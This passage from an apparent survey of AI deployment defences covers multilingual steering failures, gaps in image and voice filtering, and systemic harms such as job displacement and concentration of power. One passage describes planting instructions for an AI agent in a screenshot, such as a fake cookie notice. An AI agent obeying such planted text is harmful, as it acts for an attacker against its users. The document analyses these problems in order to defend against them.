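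Yoo and colleagues found a different failure in steering, where a cap calibrated on English would have altered a model's normal answers in 30 other languages. Speakers of those languages can therefore be less protected by one defence while another disrupts their ordinary use of the model. Developers could find such differences by measuring misses and false alarms separately for each language, although they would need fluent speakers to label the examples. Open-weight models can help because local developers can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect.

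Images need their own defences because a guard model that takes only text cannot inspect them. An attacker can put instructions for an agent in a screenshot, as Foerster and colleagues did with their fake cookie notice. A provider can run an image classifier on its own service, but the classifier does not check images that offenders generate elsewhere with open-weight models, where some of the worst misuse takes place. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

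A service can convert speech to text and run its existing classifiers on the transcript, but the transcript leaves out the speaker's voice. The sentence "I've lost my phone, please call me on this number" is harmless in most recordings, but becomes part of a fraud when a parent hears it in a clone of their daughter's voice. Detecting the fraud would require examining the sound itself and establishing whether the daughter had agreed to the use of her voice. Spoken conversation also leaves less time for checks, because a pause that a reader would hardly notice can interrupt it.

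### Harms that no single exchange contains

Some effects of AI come from millions of acceptable uses. Suppose an insurer uses a model to draft replies to customers and, a year later, employs 25 people for work that used to take 40. Every exchange with the model produced an accurate, polite letter. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would flag none of these exchanges, and a review of the insurer's account would find no misuse. Whether the other 15 people find work depends on employers, training and public policy.

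Bengio and colleagues class effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as systemic risks, separate from misuse and malfunction. A person who asks a model for advice before every decision may slowly lose confidence in their own judgement, even if each piece of advice is good. The emotional reliance that OpenAI tries to detect is an extreme form of this. It is hard to say whether or when a service should intervene in milder cases.

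Concentration of power is also hard to prevent with deployment defences. A government or company that uses AI to do the work of thousands of staff depends less on people who might refuse an improper order. Most of its requests to the model might be routine office work. A provider could ban an openly repressive customer, but it would have no reason to stop the gradual replacement of staff in an ordinary ministry.

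Deployment defences can add to this concentration. When access to the most capable models depends on a few companies' classifiers and vetting, those companies decide which laboratories, hospitals and security teams may use the models, and for what purposes.
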